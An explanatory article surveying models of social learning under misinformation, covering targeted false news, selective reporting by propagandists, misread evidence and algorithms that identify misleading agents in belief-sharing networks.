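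If every split of the misinformation between the two sides is equally likely, the Bayesian society fails 40 per cent of the time and the naive one 20 per cent. But a society counts as failing if any agent acts wrongly. When the Bayesian society in this example fails, the half that started on the right side still acts correctly, whereas when the naive society fails, every agent acts wrongly. The expected share of agents who act wrongly is therefore 20 per cent in both. If misinformation made up less than a sixth of messages, both societies would always learn the truth.

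Urging naive agents to think about accuracy has mixed effects too. *When do Misinformation Policies (not) Work?* (2022) describes a case in which much of the misinformation happens to support the true hypothesis, such as outlandish claims about the benefits of a safe vaccine. If agents learn to discard such claims, most of the messages they still accept may support the false hypothesis.

### Dense and sparse networks

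How many informed agents does a network need? In a complete network of n agents, let each uninformed agent give weight 1/(n+1) to every agent and to its own news. Even if the outsider targets every uninformed agent, a random walk is m times as likely to stop at one of the m informed agents as at someone's news. Everyone's belief in the truth is therefore

m / (m + 1)

One informed agent keeps beliefs at 0.5 and three keep them at 0.75, whether the network has ten members or ten million.

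Mostagir and colleagues extend this to dense networks, meaning those in which any two agents are joined by a path whose weights multiply to at least 1/(n + δ), for some fixed δ. They prove that each agent's belief in the truth is then at least m/(m + δ + 1), wherever the informed agents sit and whichever agents the outsider targets. The bound holds even if the outsider targets everyone, so the cost of a target doesn't matter here.

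Density in this sense depends on weights as much as on links. A star has few links, but it counts as dense if the outer agents put almost all their weight on the centre and only 1/(n+1) on their own news. If they weight the two equally, the star is not dense, and informed outer agents can protect it only if their number grows with the network. A complete network also loses its protection if everybody keeps a fixed weight on their own news. With a weight of 0.4, three informed agents among 1,000 can keep beliefs in the truth at only about 0.004 when the outsider targets all the others. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that people with more contacts put less weight on their own news.

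In a sparse network, the truth has to pass through many agents, and each mixes in the false news it receives. Suppose the agents form a ring, and each gives equal weight to its own news and to the agent before it. If the outsider targets everyone uninformed, the first agent after an informed one has a belief of 0.5 in the truth, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125. Protecting such a ring requires a fixed fraction of the agents to be informed and evenly spaced. If agents instead give their own news a weight of only 1/(n+1), where n is the number of agents, two informed agents on opposite sides keep all beliefs above about 0.6, however large the ring. Two informed agents next to each other do hardly better than one, and the belief of the last agent before them drops to about 0.37.

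When all positions in a network are equivalent, each agent gives its own news the same weight as one neighbour's, and the informed agents are placed symmetrically, a cut-off of 0.5 means that each uninformed agent needs one informed neighbour. If 1,000 agents have four neighbours each, that takes at least 200 informed agents, compared with one in the complete network.

A direct link to an informed agent doesn't always keep an agent from being misled. In another example, a large group of uninformed agents all listen to one another, and one of them also listens to an informed agent outside the group. The agent with this link still becomes almost certain of the false hypothesis as the group grows, because the informed agent is only one of the many agents it listens to.

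Mostagir and colleagues mixed the equal-weight ring with the complete network and proved that there is a critical mixture. With more of the ring than this, the number of agents the outsider misleads grows without limit as the network grows. With less, the outsider misleads nobody. The change is sudden, even though beliefs change smoothly with the mixture, because agents far from any informed agent on the ring all hold nearly the same belief and cross the cut-off together. For 1,000 agents with three informed, the formulas give a belief of 0.75 in the complete network, 0.5 when the ring makes up 0.4 per cent of the mixture and 0.33 when it makes up 1 per cent. The critical mixture is almost a complete network because even a small share of the ring multiplies the weight agents put on their own news several times.

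Karimi, Oliveira and Pacheco (2024), in *Misinformation Dissemination*, found the opposite effect of density. In their simulations, misinformation spreads like an infection, and denser networks consistently end up with more believers. Each extra link there gives an agent another chance to catch the false belief, whereas in the averaging model it dilutes the agent's own false news. So whether density protects people depends on which model better describes how they form beliefs.

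### A village advice network

Mostagir and colleagues also computed the outsider's best strategy on a real network of 144 people in an Indian village, whose 320 links record who exchanges advice with whom. They made one villager informed, set the cost of a target and the cut-off both at 0.5, and set everyone's weight on their own news at 1/144.

When the informed villager was Agent 70, who has seven links, the outsider could not mislead anyone, even by targeting all the others. When it was Agent 59, who has two links and is more peripheral, the outsider did best by targeting 67 people, which misled all but three of the uninformed villagers. With a cut-off of 0.75, two well-placed informed villagers were enough to protect everyone, while five badly placed ones were not. A complete network would have needed three informed villagers, regardless of their positions.

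Only the links in this study are real, and the weight of 1/144 strongly favours the informed villager. If villagers gave their own news as much weight as one neighbour's view, and the outsider targeted everyone except Agent 70, the limiting-belief formula implies that the other 143 villagers' beliefs in the truth would add up to at most seven, the number of Agent 70's links. Their average would be below 0.05, so even the best-placed informed villager would protect hardly anyone.

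### Unequal access to informed agents

Informed people tend to cluster. In *Social Inequality and the Spread of Misinformation*, Mostagir and Siderius (2023) divide the network into communities whose members link more often with one another than with other communities. Inequality rises when communities become more closed or when informed agents are spread less evenly among them.

If communities are equally large and the outsider can target agents freely, more inequality never makes a vulnerable society safe, but it can reduce the number of agents who are misled. When communities are nearly closed, those with many informed agents are safe and the others are misled. Adding a few links between communities can spread false beliefs to the safe ones without bringing the others enough accurate information to protect them. In one simulation, a planner with a small budget for building links between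 three communities did better by leaving part of it unspent.

Concentrating informed agents in one community can also harm that community. In another example, one community has an eighth of the population and three informed agents, a second has three quarters of the population and one informed agent, and a third has the remaining eighth and none. Agents in different communities link with probability 0.2. As the probability of links within communities rises to 0.5, the outsider becomes able to mislead everyone, including the community with three informed agents, even though its members gain direct links to those agents. This happens because the large community's beliefs have become less accurate, and it supplies much of what everyone hears.

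When targeting people is expensive, some inequality can protect everybody. Mostagir and Siderius give an example with three equal communities in which 3 per cent, 1 per cent and none of the members are informed, and targeting a person costs slightly more than 0.8. If the communities mix freely, the outsider targets everyone and misleads everyone. If they are somewhat closed, the best-informed community resists. Misleading the other two thirds of the population wouldn't cover the cost of targeting everyone, so the outsider must leave at least a sixth of the population untargeted to make a profit. This reduces the amount of false news, and the middle community resists too. Only a third of the population is then left to mislead, and the outsider can't profitably target enough people to mislead even the community with no informed members. Mostagir and Siderius call this protection contagion.

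The same effect can make it a mistake to distribute informed agents evenly. In a simulation with 100 agents in two equal communities and a cost just above 0.5, placing three informed agents in one community and one in the other protected everyone, but placing two in each did not. However, protection contagion needs contact between communities. If communities form a long line and each links only to its neighbors, informed agents concentrated at one end protect only a limited number of communities, even if those agents are a large fraction of the population.

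### If targets are free or agents average geometrically

If targeting agents costs the outsider nothing, it targets everybody. Protection contagion then disappears, self-reliant societies are no longer safe and general scepticism can't backfire, but the guarantee for dense networks remains. When targeting does have a cost, making agents easier to turn can also reduce the number turned. Suppose three uninformed agents are in a line with an informed one at the end, and each target costs between 1 and 1.5. If agents act on the false hypothesis once their belief in it exceeds 0.35, the outsider targets two and turns all three. If the threshold is 0.2, it targets one and turns two, because turning the remaining agent isn't worth the cost of a second target.

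The form of averaging matters even more. Oukaci and colleagues proved that agents with honest data learn the truth under any of the usual rules, but here the rule affects which agents can be misled. *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference* (Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a zero belief under geometric averaging as a veto, and suggests that linear averaging can be more robust against attacks because it gives agents no such power. In the outsider's network, though, the informed agents hold the veto, because they assign zero belief to the false hypothesis. Under geometric averaging, a single one of them would protect every agent the truth can reach, in a dense or a sparse network.

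That protection can fail if the informed agents are only 99.9 per cent sure and stay so, because their log-belief ratio remains fixed while the evidence in everyone else's news keeps growing. If the outsider targets all the uninformed agents, they all become certain of the false hypothesis, however many informed agents there are. The dense-network guarantee therefore depends on linear averaging, which limits the effect of false news, no matter how much there is.

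Linear averaging also makes small amounts of false news more effective. Once false news exceeds 0.4 times the rate of real news, a targeted agent's own account tends to zero, and sending more has no further effect in the long run. Under geometric averaging, the amount continues to matter. In the three-agent example with p = 0.7, if the outsider targets only agent 2 and agent 3 is almost certain of the truth, false signals added to the real ones would have to reach agent 2 at more than 0.64 times the rate of real news to turn it, because the real news that agent 1 receives also keeps accumulating.

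## Can selected or misread data mislead as well as fabricated data?

An agent can promote a false hypothesis without inventing any data. A valve sensor with p = 0.55 gives the wrong reading 45 per cent of the time, so the agent can keep taking readings and pass on only the wrong ones. It needs about 2.2 readings for each one it reports, and its neighbours receive exactly what they would from an agent that made up a false reading every round. The threshold for steering the network to the false hypothesis is also the same, at a little over 9 per cent of the centrality. With better sensors the agent can still select wrong readings, but it has to take more readings to find them, ten for every wrong one at p = 0.9.

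### Scientists who test two options

Philosophers of science study selection with a model that Bala and Goyal introduced in 1998 and Zollman later applied to scientific communities. Scientists choose between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, and nobody knows which. Suppose B is better. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, those whose belief is above 0.5 give B to n patients and share the results with their neighbours. The others use A and learn nothing about B from their own patients. Everyone then uses Bayes' rule to update their belief on all the results they have seen.

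These agents share data instead of beliefs, so nobody averages, and a result travels only one link. If s of the n patients recover, the study adds

(2s − n) · ln( (0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε) )

to the log-belief ratio of everyone who sees it. With ε = 0.05, each recovery counts +0.20 and each failure −0.20, the same as readings from the weak valve sensor.

Even in an honest community, if early bad luck pushes every scientist's belief below 0.5, nobody tests B any more and the error becomes permanent. Zollman found that sparse networks often do better because a run of bad results reaches fewer people before others have collected good ones.

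Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, added a single agent whose experiments tend to favour the worse option and who never changes its behaviour. The agent runs the experiments it reports, but draws its results from a different distribution than everyone else. They concluded that its presence prevents the community from ever converging to the truth. In later work they discussed a real case of biased methods in studies of drugs meant to stop heart failure. Industry paid for studies that measured irregular heartbeats, and these found the drugs highly successful, but studies that counted deaths found that the drugs killed patients.

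### A propagandist with genuine studies

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a way to mislead without even a biased experiment. The historians Oreskes and Conway call it the tobacco strategy. From the 1950s, US cigarette makers publicised independent research that happened to suit them, and also paid for their own research and published only the convenient results.

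The model adds policy makers, who run no experiments and influence nobody. They start out sceptical of B, with beliefs in it between 0 and 0.5. Each hears from k of the K scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends the policy makers only those that favour A. The policy makers apply Bayes' rule to everything they receive, without accounting for the propagandist's selection.

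Suppose four studies of ten patients each report 7, 6, 5 and 4 recoveries. Together, 22 of the 40 patients recovered, or 55 per cent, which would raise an undecided reader's belief that B is better to 0.69. If the propagandist forwards only the last study, an undecided reader who sees nothing else lowers that belief to 0.40.

Over many rounds, the outcome depends on which side supplies more evidence. With ε = 0.05 and ten patients per study, 26 per cent of honest studies favour A by chance. Averaged over all studies, these give the propagandist 0.16 nats per study, while each study the policy maker hears about directly gives an average of 0.20 nats for the truth. Suppose 20 scientists all test B and a policy maker listens to ten of them. Each round then brings 2.0 nats for B from those ten scientists and 3.2 nats against it from the propagandist. A policy maker who started with a credence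 of 0.25 in B would typically be below 0.001 after five rounds. To end up with the truth, this policy maker would have to listen to more than 79 per cent of the scientists.

That figure is so high partly because a chance result can reach the policy maker twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If policy makers recognised duplicates, 44 per cent would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues found the propagandist weaker in simulations without the double counting, especially against policy makers with many contacts.

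Weatherall and colleagues ran their main simulations with 4 to 50 scientists, 1 to 1,000 patients per study and success rates for B from 0.51 to 0.7, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Each scientist shared results either with two neighbors in a ring or with all the others, and a run ended when the scientists agreed. For a wide range of settings, policy makers became nearly certain that A was better while the scientists became certain that B was. Without the propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs were highly accurate. Weatherall and colleagues report average final beliefs, so their results don't show what proportion of policy makers ended up wrong. They also left out runs in which the scientists failed to find the truth, which were at most a tenth of the total. Policy makers usually went wrong in those runs too.

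More scientists don't necessarily help. If a policy maker has time to listen to only five, each additional scientist gives the propagandist another source of misleading chance results. A long scientific debate can also hurt. When the propagandist's evidence outweighs what policy makers hear from scientists, each further round lowers their confidence in the true hypothesis, so the public does better if scientists agree quickly. Sparse networks, which protect scientists from premature agreement, can therefore be worse for the people who rely on those scientists.

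### Many small studies or a few large ones

The propagandist can also run its own studies of B, using the same honest methods as everyone else, and publish only those that favour A. Suppose it can enrol 1,000 patients and B works 55 per cent of the time. The table shows what it can expect to publish, depending on how it divides the patients among studies.

| Patients per study | Number of studies | Studies that favour A | Evidence against B, in nats |
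|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 450 | 90 |
| 10 | 100 | 26 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0007 | 0.001 |

If the propagandist reported all of the same 1,000 patients, they would provide 20 nats in favour of B, however they were grouped. With one patient per study, the propagandist can select individual patients and publish 450 failures without a single recovery. A large study has to report its recoveries and failures together, so chance mostly cancels out within each study and the propagandist usually has no result against B to publish.

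The same applies to studies by independent scientists. With 100 patients per study instead of ten, the policy maker in the earlier example would need to hear from about 8 per cent of the scientists instead of 79 per cent. With five patients per study, even hearing from every scientist would not be enough, because of the double counting. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies, that scientists combine small ones before publishing, and that careers depend less on the number of papers. They also conclude that forwarding other people's results is often more effective than producing biased research, since it costs little and nobody can trace the data to the industry.

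Selection does not require bad intentions. In another version of the model, a journalist who wants to be fair passes on one study supporting each side in every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist chose two studies at random, and balance never made their beliefs more accurate than random choice did. With ten patients per study and ε = 0.05, a balanced pair provides about 0.11 nats of evidence on average, compared with 0.40 for a random pair. If every study had one patient, the two studies in a balanced pair would always cancel each other out and the policy makers would learn nothing.

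The two-option model gives the propagandist an endless supply of chance results. *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) simulates a debate in which the evidence can run out. Thirty agents investigate nine factual questions, some of which bear on the hypothesis, and share what they find. All of them know how the facts relate to one another, so they never misread an argument. When a quarter of the agents shared only true facts that pointed the wrong way, the average error was about twice that of an honest community between steps 10 and 50. The ratio then grew, because the honest community had nearly reached the best possible answer by about step 70. These averages include the runs, about a fifth of the total, in which no misleading fact existed and these agents had nothing to share.

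A milder strategy in the same simulations, also without false statements, was to investigate and repeat facts that reveal little. This slowed the community because each agent could pass on only one fact per step, but the other agents eventually filled in what was missing.

### Does it help to trust outliers less?

Holman and Bruner explored letting scientists choose whom to trust. According to Weatherall and colleagues, scientists who could ignore results too improbable given their own beliefs did better when studies were large. If B works 55 per cent of the time, a study of ten patients will still have at most three recoveries about once in ten studies, so such a result is unremarkable. Thirty recoveries among 100 patients would happen less than once in a million studies, so a biased experimenter who reports that result stands out.

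This test is less useful against a propagandist who forwards other people's work, because each study is individually plausible and only the collection is skewed. It would help more to know how many studies exist. If 20 scientists each test B on ten patients, about five studies will favour A if B is better and about ten if B is worse. A policy maker who knows there were 20 studies and receives five unfavourable ones should conclude that B is probably better, even if the propagandist is the only source. (Weatherall and colleagues mention adjusting for selection as a possible defence but don't model it.)

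Judging sources by their conclusions is riskier. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) let agents in the two-option model treat evidence as less certain the more the source's beliefs differ from their own. The community can then split permanently into a group that is right and a group that is wrong, even though nobody is trying to mislead anyone. A scientist who has come to favour A stops testing B, so only results from scientists who believe in B could correct the mistake, and the scientists who most need those results give them the least weight. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) reports that such splits occur whatever the structure of the network. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) found that even when a community eventually agrees on the truth, discounting good evidence delays that consensus.

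The remedy backfires because someone who is wrong can find a well-informed scientist as extreme as a biased one. It works best when agents compare data with the results that honest sampling would produce by chance, and worst when they judge others' honesty by whether those others agree with them.

### Misreading in good faith

Agents can pass on all their data and still mislead if they have the wrong likelihoods. The threshold doesn't depend on intentions, so a sincere mistake does exactly as much damage as a deliberate distortion with the same values. Independent mistakes often cancel out, as the random distortions did in the earlier simulations. Mistakes don't cancel out when many people make the same one, for instance because they learned it from one another.

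Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides illustrate this with two communities that want to know whether a vaccine is effective. In both, 70 per cent of people are vaccinated. Both communities track the share of severe cases that occurs among the vaccinated, but they expect different shares.

| Expected share of severe cases among the vaccinated | Moderate community | Demanding community |
|---|---|---|
| If the vaccine is effective | 30% | 5% |
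| If it is not | 70% | 80% |

Now suppose both communities observe that 40 per cent of severe cases are vaccinated. Since 70 per cent of people are vaccinated, the vaccine is effective, preventing about 71 per cent of severe disease. The moderate community draws the right conclusion, gaining 0.17 nats per case. The demanding community loses 0.17 nats per case because, by its standards, a vaccinated patient is 16 times as likely if the vaccine doesn't work, while an unvaccinated patient is only about five times as likely if it does. The 40 per cent of cases that count against the vaccine outweigh the 60 per cent that count in its favour. If the communities share only beliefs, both will reject the vaccine once the demanding one has more than about 49 per cent of the centrality.

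### When interpretations spread

If the communities also share their likelihoods, both end up judging their data by the same standard, which is closer to that of the community with more influence over interpretations. This can help or harm them. In the table, the dominant community has 90 per cent of this influence, and the figures are the average evidence per round that the vaccine works.

| Dominant in beliefs | Dominant in interpretations | Sharing beliefs only | Sharing both |
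|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | Moderate | −0.14, both reject it | +0.16, both accept it |
| Moderate | Demanding | +0.14, both accept it | −0.12, both reject it |

In the first case, sharing interpretations keeps the population from reaching the wrong answer. The demanding community still has most of the influence over beliefs, but it now reads its own hospital data by the moderate standard. In the second case, the moderate community adopts a standard by which its own data look like failure, and it leads everyone to the wrong answer. Neither community sees the other's data. Since both observe the same share of cases, only influence over interpretations matters here, and the population reaches the wrong answer if the demanding community has more than about 64 per cent of that influence.

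Sharing can mislead communities even when each reads its own data correctly. Suppose the vaccine is less effective in the moderate community, where half of the severe cases are among the vaccinated, while the figure in the demanding community is 5 per cent. Each community sees what it expects of an effective vaccine there. If they share only their beliefs, both learn that the vaccine works. But if the demanding community has 90 per cent of the influence over interpretations and the moderate one has 90 per cent of the influence over beliefs, sharing both beliefs and interpretations makes everyone reject the vaccine. A single standard can't fit both sets of data, and the shared one is close to the demanding community's. It therefore misreads the moderate community's data, which have the most influence on what everyone believes.

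Agents can agree confidently despite such an error. In a variant where the vaccine works in one community but not the other, both communities come to accept it if they share only beliefs, at a rate of about 0.03 nats a round. If they also share interpretations, they reject it about ten times as fast. The speed depends only on how much better one hypothesis fits the data under the shared interpretation, which may itself be wrong.

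Agents in this model never check their likelihoods against their readings, so the demanding community cannot learn that its standard is too strict, however much hospital data it receives. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides acknowledge that real people might revise a standard that keeps failing, and this might correct some misreadings. Their two communities are also invented, so the example shows what could happen but not how often it does.

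### Small mistakes about other people

In the vaccine example, the demanding community's expectations are far from the data. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, proved that even a tiny mistake about other people can mislead agents. Their agents want to learn a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as the quality of a product. Each gets one private signal at the start, then meets a random person in every round and sees which of two actions that person takes, such as recommending the product or not. People's actions depend on their tastes as well as their beliefs. If everyone knows how tastes vary in the population, everyone learns the true quality.

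But suppose people slightly underestimate how many recommendations are fake. Say 2 per cent of the population always recommend the product, but everyone thinks only 1 per cent do. Suppose also that a share q of genuine customers recommend a product they believe has quality q, on a scale from 0 to 1. When everybody believes the quality is 0.5, they expect 50.5 per cent of people to recommend it, but 51 per cent do. They explain the difference by raising their estimate of the quality to 0.505. More genuine customers then recommend the product, the share is again higher than expected, and people raise their estimate again.

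If everyone sees all recommendations in each round, the estimate reaches about 0.75 after 70 rounds and keeps rising towards 1, whatever the true quality. Frick and colleagues use a simplified process of this kind to explain their result, and prove that the estimate also approaches 1 when people see one action at a time. More generally, for any value in the range, arbitrarily small misperceptions of other people's tastes can make everyone certain of that value, regardless of the truth.

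Some small misperceptions have less extreme effects. For a broad class of smooth distributions of tastes, any mistake means that people can end up believing only a finite number of values, so they can't distinguish many different truths. Frick and colleagues call the cause decoupling. As people learn more from others, they give less weight to their own first signal. Other people's actions depend on the truth only through beliefs, so these beliefs eventually stop responding to the facts.

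A few better-informed agents can prevent this if they know the true distribution of tastes and exactly how many others are mistaken. They then learn the truth, and the others come close to it if their own mistake is small enough. But if the better-informed agents are even slightly wrong about the number of mistaken agents, everyone can again become certain of the same false value.

The averaging networks described so far are less easily misled because their agents receive new data in every round and choose between only a few hypotheses. Frick and colleagues show that when agents keep receiving private signals, a slight misperception causes only a slight error, unless the signals are very weak. They also show that with a fixed, finite list of hypotheses, everyone still learns the truth if the misperception is small enough, although the tolerance shrinks towards zero as the list gets finer.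 Similarly, a small error in the likelihoods of an averaging network changes the total evidence only a little, so it can reverse the outcome only when the evidence for the two sides is already close to balanced.

Other models of people learning from one another's actions give mixed results. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) cites work by Bohren and Hauser in which learning still succeeds despite many kinds of minor mistakes. Frick and colleagues attribute the difference to an assumption in that work that rules out decoupling. The 2024 paper also cites a case where a mistake helps. People who slightly underestimate how well informed others are may do better, in that only a finite number of them act wrongly on average.

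*Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) identifies a new way for learning to fail, in which agents misread missing evidence. Its agents are slightly wrong about the rule that determines which of their predecessors' actions they see. When they don't see an action, they can take its absence as a sign that the predecessor made a particular choice, and the resulting errors persist. Arbitrarily small mistakes about the rule can destroy learning, even when agents who understood the rule correctly would learn the truth under either the real rule or the imagined one. No single margin of error is therefore safe for all viewing rules, though each rule may have a safe margin of its own.

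## Can honest agents work out who is misleading them?

Averaging spreads the misleading agents' evidence and also makes those agents harder to identify. Suppose the three valve sensors use the weights given earlier and have p = 0.8, but C's sensor is wired backwards. The agents gradually discount old evidence, with δ = 0.1. Let ρₖ be the log-belief ratio in favour of the truth that agent k shares just before the averaging step. In the long run, ρₖ averages 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.29 for C. All three lean towards the truth, so C looks like an honest agent with a slightly worse sensor. If A had the backward sensor instead, all three would lean towards the false hypothesis, and the direction of their beliefs would not distinguish the honest agents from A.

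### Working backwards from shared beliefs

Shumovskaia and colleagues therefore study how beliefs change from round to round. Their observer sees every belief the agents share, but not their readings, their likelihoods or the combination weights. The shared log-belief ratios follow the recursion

ρₖ(t) = (1 − δ) · Σⱼ aⱼₖ · ρⱼ(t−1) + δ · xₖ(t)

where xₖ(t) is the log-likelihood ratio of agent k's latest reading. The first term is what k would share if it had only its neighbours' beliefs and its own earlier one to go on. Whatever is left over must come from k's data. Taking averages over many rounds and solving for x gives

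average xₖ = [ average ρₖ − (1 − δ) · Σⱼ aⱼₖ · average ρⱼ ] / δ

For sensor C, averaging alone would produce a ratio of 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.598 + 0.6 × 0.287) = 0.370, but C's ratio is 0.287. Dividing the difference of −0.083 by 0.1 gives −0.83 nats, the evidence rate of a backward sensor with p = 0.8. C's belief favours the truth only because C keeps averaging it with its neighbours' beliefs.

This calculation needs the weights, which the observer has to estimate from chance fluctuations. If a lucky run of readings puts A's ratio 0.1 above its average, C's ratio will be 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.036 higher than usual in the next round. A similar rise in B's ratio has no direct effect on C, because C gives B no weight. Subtracting the averages from both sides of the recursion removes the unknown evidence rates, so the observer can estimate the weights first. The algorithm repeats these steps in every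 round:

1. It converts the shared beliefs into log-belief ratios and subtracts each agent's average over the last M rounds.
2. It predicts each agent's deviation from everyone's deviations in the previous round, using its current estimate of the weights.
3. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared prediction error. The size of the adjustment depends on a learning rate μ.
4. It uses the new weights to calculate what averaging alone would have produced, and attributes the rest to each agent's own data.

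At the end, the observer assigns to each agent the hypothesis that its data favour over the most alternatives.

An earlier method, in *Explainability and Graph Learning from Social Interactions* (Shumovskaia, Ntemos and colleagues, 2022), could recover a hidden network from beliefs but needed the evidence rates in advance. *Discovering Influencers in Opinion Formation over Social Graphs* (Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2022) presents a version that estimates both the network and the rates. In a simulation of 20 agents choosing among five hypotheses, with δ = 0.05, the algorithm recovered the network's weights almost perfectly with a window of M = 50 rounds. Windows of one or ten rounds left larger errors.

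The method depends on every agent's data varying in a way that other agents' data don't fully explain. A stubborn agent that broadcasts a constant belief breaks this condition. Its ratio never deviates from its average, so the observer cannot learn how much weight others give it, and attributes its influence to their data instead. Suppose A is stubborn with a log-belief ratio of −r and the algorithm starts from a guess that B gives A no weight. It would then estimate B's evidence rate as 0.83 − 3.6r, and honest B would appear to be misleading as soon as A gave the false hypothesis a probability above about 0.56. (A belief that never changes is easy to notice, so a careful observer would deal with A separately.)

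### How many rounds the observer needs

Shumovskaia and colleagues bound the probability of assigning a wrong hypothesis to an agent. For an agent whose data can tell all the hypotheses apart, the bound is

4V / (M · D) + a term of order μ/δ² + a term of order 1/(δ⁵M²)

Here V is the total variance of all agents' log-likelihood ratios in one round, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the readings the agent receives and those it would receive under the wrong hypothesis. More rounds and a larger divergence both reduce the error.

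The proof contains a mistake that understates how much the divergence matters. It bounds the average squared error of the estimated evidence rates, then uses the same number to bound the average error, which doesn't follow. Chebyshev's inequality, which works with squared errors, fixes the argument and changes the first term to 8V / (M · D²). For the three valve sensors, lowering p from 0.8 to 0.55 raises the published term only from 18/M to 24/M, as if weak sensors were hardly more difficult to classify. The corrected term rises from 43/M to about 2,400/M.

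Both versions are conservative. An observer who knew the weights exactly could recover every xₖ(t) and would only need to average each sensor's values. A backward sensor's average would be two standard errors below zero after about seven rounds at p = 0.8 and about 400 rounds at p = 0.55.

When the discount parameter δ is smaller, an agent's own data have less effect on the beliefs it shares, and the estimation errors are larger. Halving δ multiplies the last term of the bound by 32, so the observer needs a window nearly six times as long to compensate. The guarantee is therefore weakest for agents with long memories, and it doesn't cover the agents in the threshold theorem, who never discount.

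### Are the agents hardest to identify the least harmful?

An agent whose data favour neither hypothesis on average is impossible to classify, but it does no lasting harm. For other agents, a higher bound on the chance of misclassification does not always mean less damage. The repaired bound depends on the agent's divergence, while the damage depends on its evidence multiplied by its centrality. Suppose A and C both have backward sensors, A with p = 0.55 and C with p = 0.6. A supplies 0.020 nats of false evidence per round and C supplies 0.081. A has four times C's centrality, so the two do about equal damage, but the bound is 16 times as large for A.

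Exaggeration weakens the connection further. At p = 0.55, an agent that distorts its likelihoods with a floor of 0.005 multiplies both its average false evidence and the random variation by 26. The observer therefore still needs about 400 rounds to determine which hypothesis the agent's contributions favour, although agents of this kind need less than 4 per cent of the centrality to steer a network to the false hypothesis. An observer could identify them much sooner from the size of individual contributions, because no genuine reading from such a sensor carries so much evidence, but the algorithm uses only the averages.

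### A test with buses and cars

Shumovskaia and colleagues tested the method on images from MIRO, a collection of photographs showing toy-like objects from many angles. The agents, connected in a random network, had to decide whether the images showed a bus or a car. Each agent had its own small neural network, trained on a different section covering a quarter of the picture. The misleading agent, which observed the centre of the picture, received images of a car while all the others received images of a bus.

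The collection has only ten buses and ten cars, so the researchers trained the classifiers on nine of each, tested them on the remaining pair, and repeated this for 100 different pairs. On average, a classifier working alone was right 68 per cent of the time. The researchers then kept only the 72 pairs for which every classifier was right at least half the time, which raised the average to 81 per cent.

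With δ = 0.1 and 480 rounds, the agents identified the bus with an average accuracy of 80 per cent, so averaging with a misleading agent in the network left them no more accurate than the classifiers working alone. The algorithm identified the misleading agent with 99 per cent accuracy.

That figure applies to favourable conditions. The experiment excluded the 28 pairs in which some classifier did worse than chance. An honest agent with such a classifier may well supply evidence for the wrong hypothesis, and the algorithm would then label that agent as misleading. The experiment also had only one misleading agent, which followed the procedure throughout and did not try to avoid identification.

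### Error, malice and changes of behaviour

The algorithm cannot tell error from malice, because a backward sensor, a tampered one and a deliberate liar can all produce the same negative evidence rate. This distinction may not matter for deciding whose evidence to leave out, but it matters a great deal for deciding whom to punish or whether to repair a sensor.

The algorithm also doesn't identify which hypothesis is true. It divides the valve sensors into those whose data support "open" and those whose data support "shut", and the observer needs some other reason to believe one group. Believing the larger group works if most agents are honest, but it isn't always better than accepting the hypothesis the network settles on. If only A's sensor is backward, the network settles on the false hypothesis and the larger group is right. If B's and C's sensors are backward and A's is not, the network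 learns the truth and the larger group is wrong. The observer therefore has to know whether to expect many misleading agents or a few central ones.

Changes over time are harder to track. The algorithm can follow gradual changes in the network. When Shumovskaia and colleagues altered the links every 1,000 rounds in a simulation, it adjusted to the new weights. A higher learning rate speeds up this adjustment but makes the final estimates less accurate. The averaging window is a more serious problem, because its length, M rounds, must be much larger than 1/δ for accurate estimates, while the agents' beliefs respond over roughly 1/δ rounds. Suppose δ = 0.1, M = 50, and an agent starts reversing its data after a long honest period. The average over the window becomes negative only after 25 rounds, and by then the network's beliefs have completed about 93 per cent of their shift. A misleading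 agent that knows when a decision is due can therefore send honest data until shortly before then.

An agent that alternates between honest and reversed readings has less to gain. If it reverses its readings in 40 per cent of rounds, its average evidence rate at p = 0.8 is still +0.17 nats, so the observer will call it honest. On average it still helps the network, though much less than if it always reported honestly.

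### Who may see all the beliefs?

Everything so far requires an observer who receives every agent's belief in every round. A company that runs a sensor network or a social media platform might have this access. Shumovskaia and colleagues tried the method on three Twitter networks of 20, 26 and 28 users, built around Elon Musk and two well-known journalists. A language model scored each post about bitcoin or the current US president as positive or negative, and the researchers treated the score as the user's belief. The algorithm identified the best-known person as the most central user in all three networks.

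The researchers tested for influence and did not check whether any user was misleading others. Who follows whom is public, but the weights are not, so they assumed that users give equal weight to everyone they follow. Sentiment is also a rough measure of belief. For example, the model gave a sample post reporting a fall in the price of bitcoin a 2 per cent probability of being positive, but someone who expects the price to recover could have written it.

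Attackers can also see public beliefs. The agents studied by Ntemos and colleagues could mislead a network in either state if they knew the honest agents' centrality-weighted evidence rates, which seemed unrealistic. But the inverse-learning algorithm estimates these rates for the state that currently holds, and with symmetric sensors they are the same in the other state.

### Agents that judge their neighbours

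If no central observer exists, each agent has to judge its own neighbours. In Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2021), in *Self-aware Social Learning over Graphs*, every agent keeps two beliefs. One is the usual averaged belief. The other, πₖ, comes only from the agent's own data, and agents share both. Agent k then gives neighbour j a weight proportional to

Σ πₖ(θ) · πⱼ(θ), summed over all hypotheses θ

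which is the probability that the two are observing the same state. If A's own data make it 90 per cent sure that the valve is open and B's do the same, the sum is 0.82. If C's data make it 90 per cent sure that the valve is shut, A's sum for C is only 0.18, and it tends to zero as both collect more readings.

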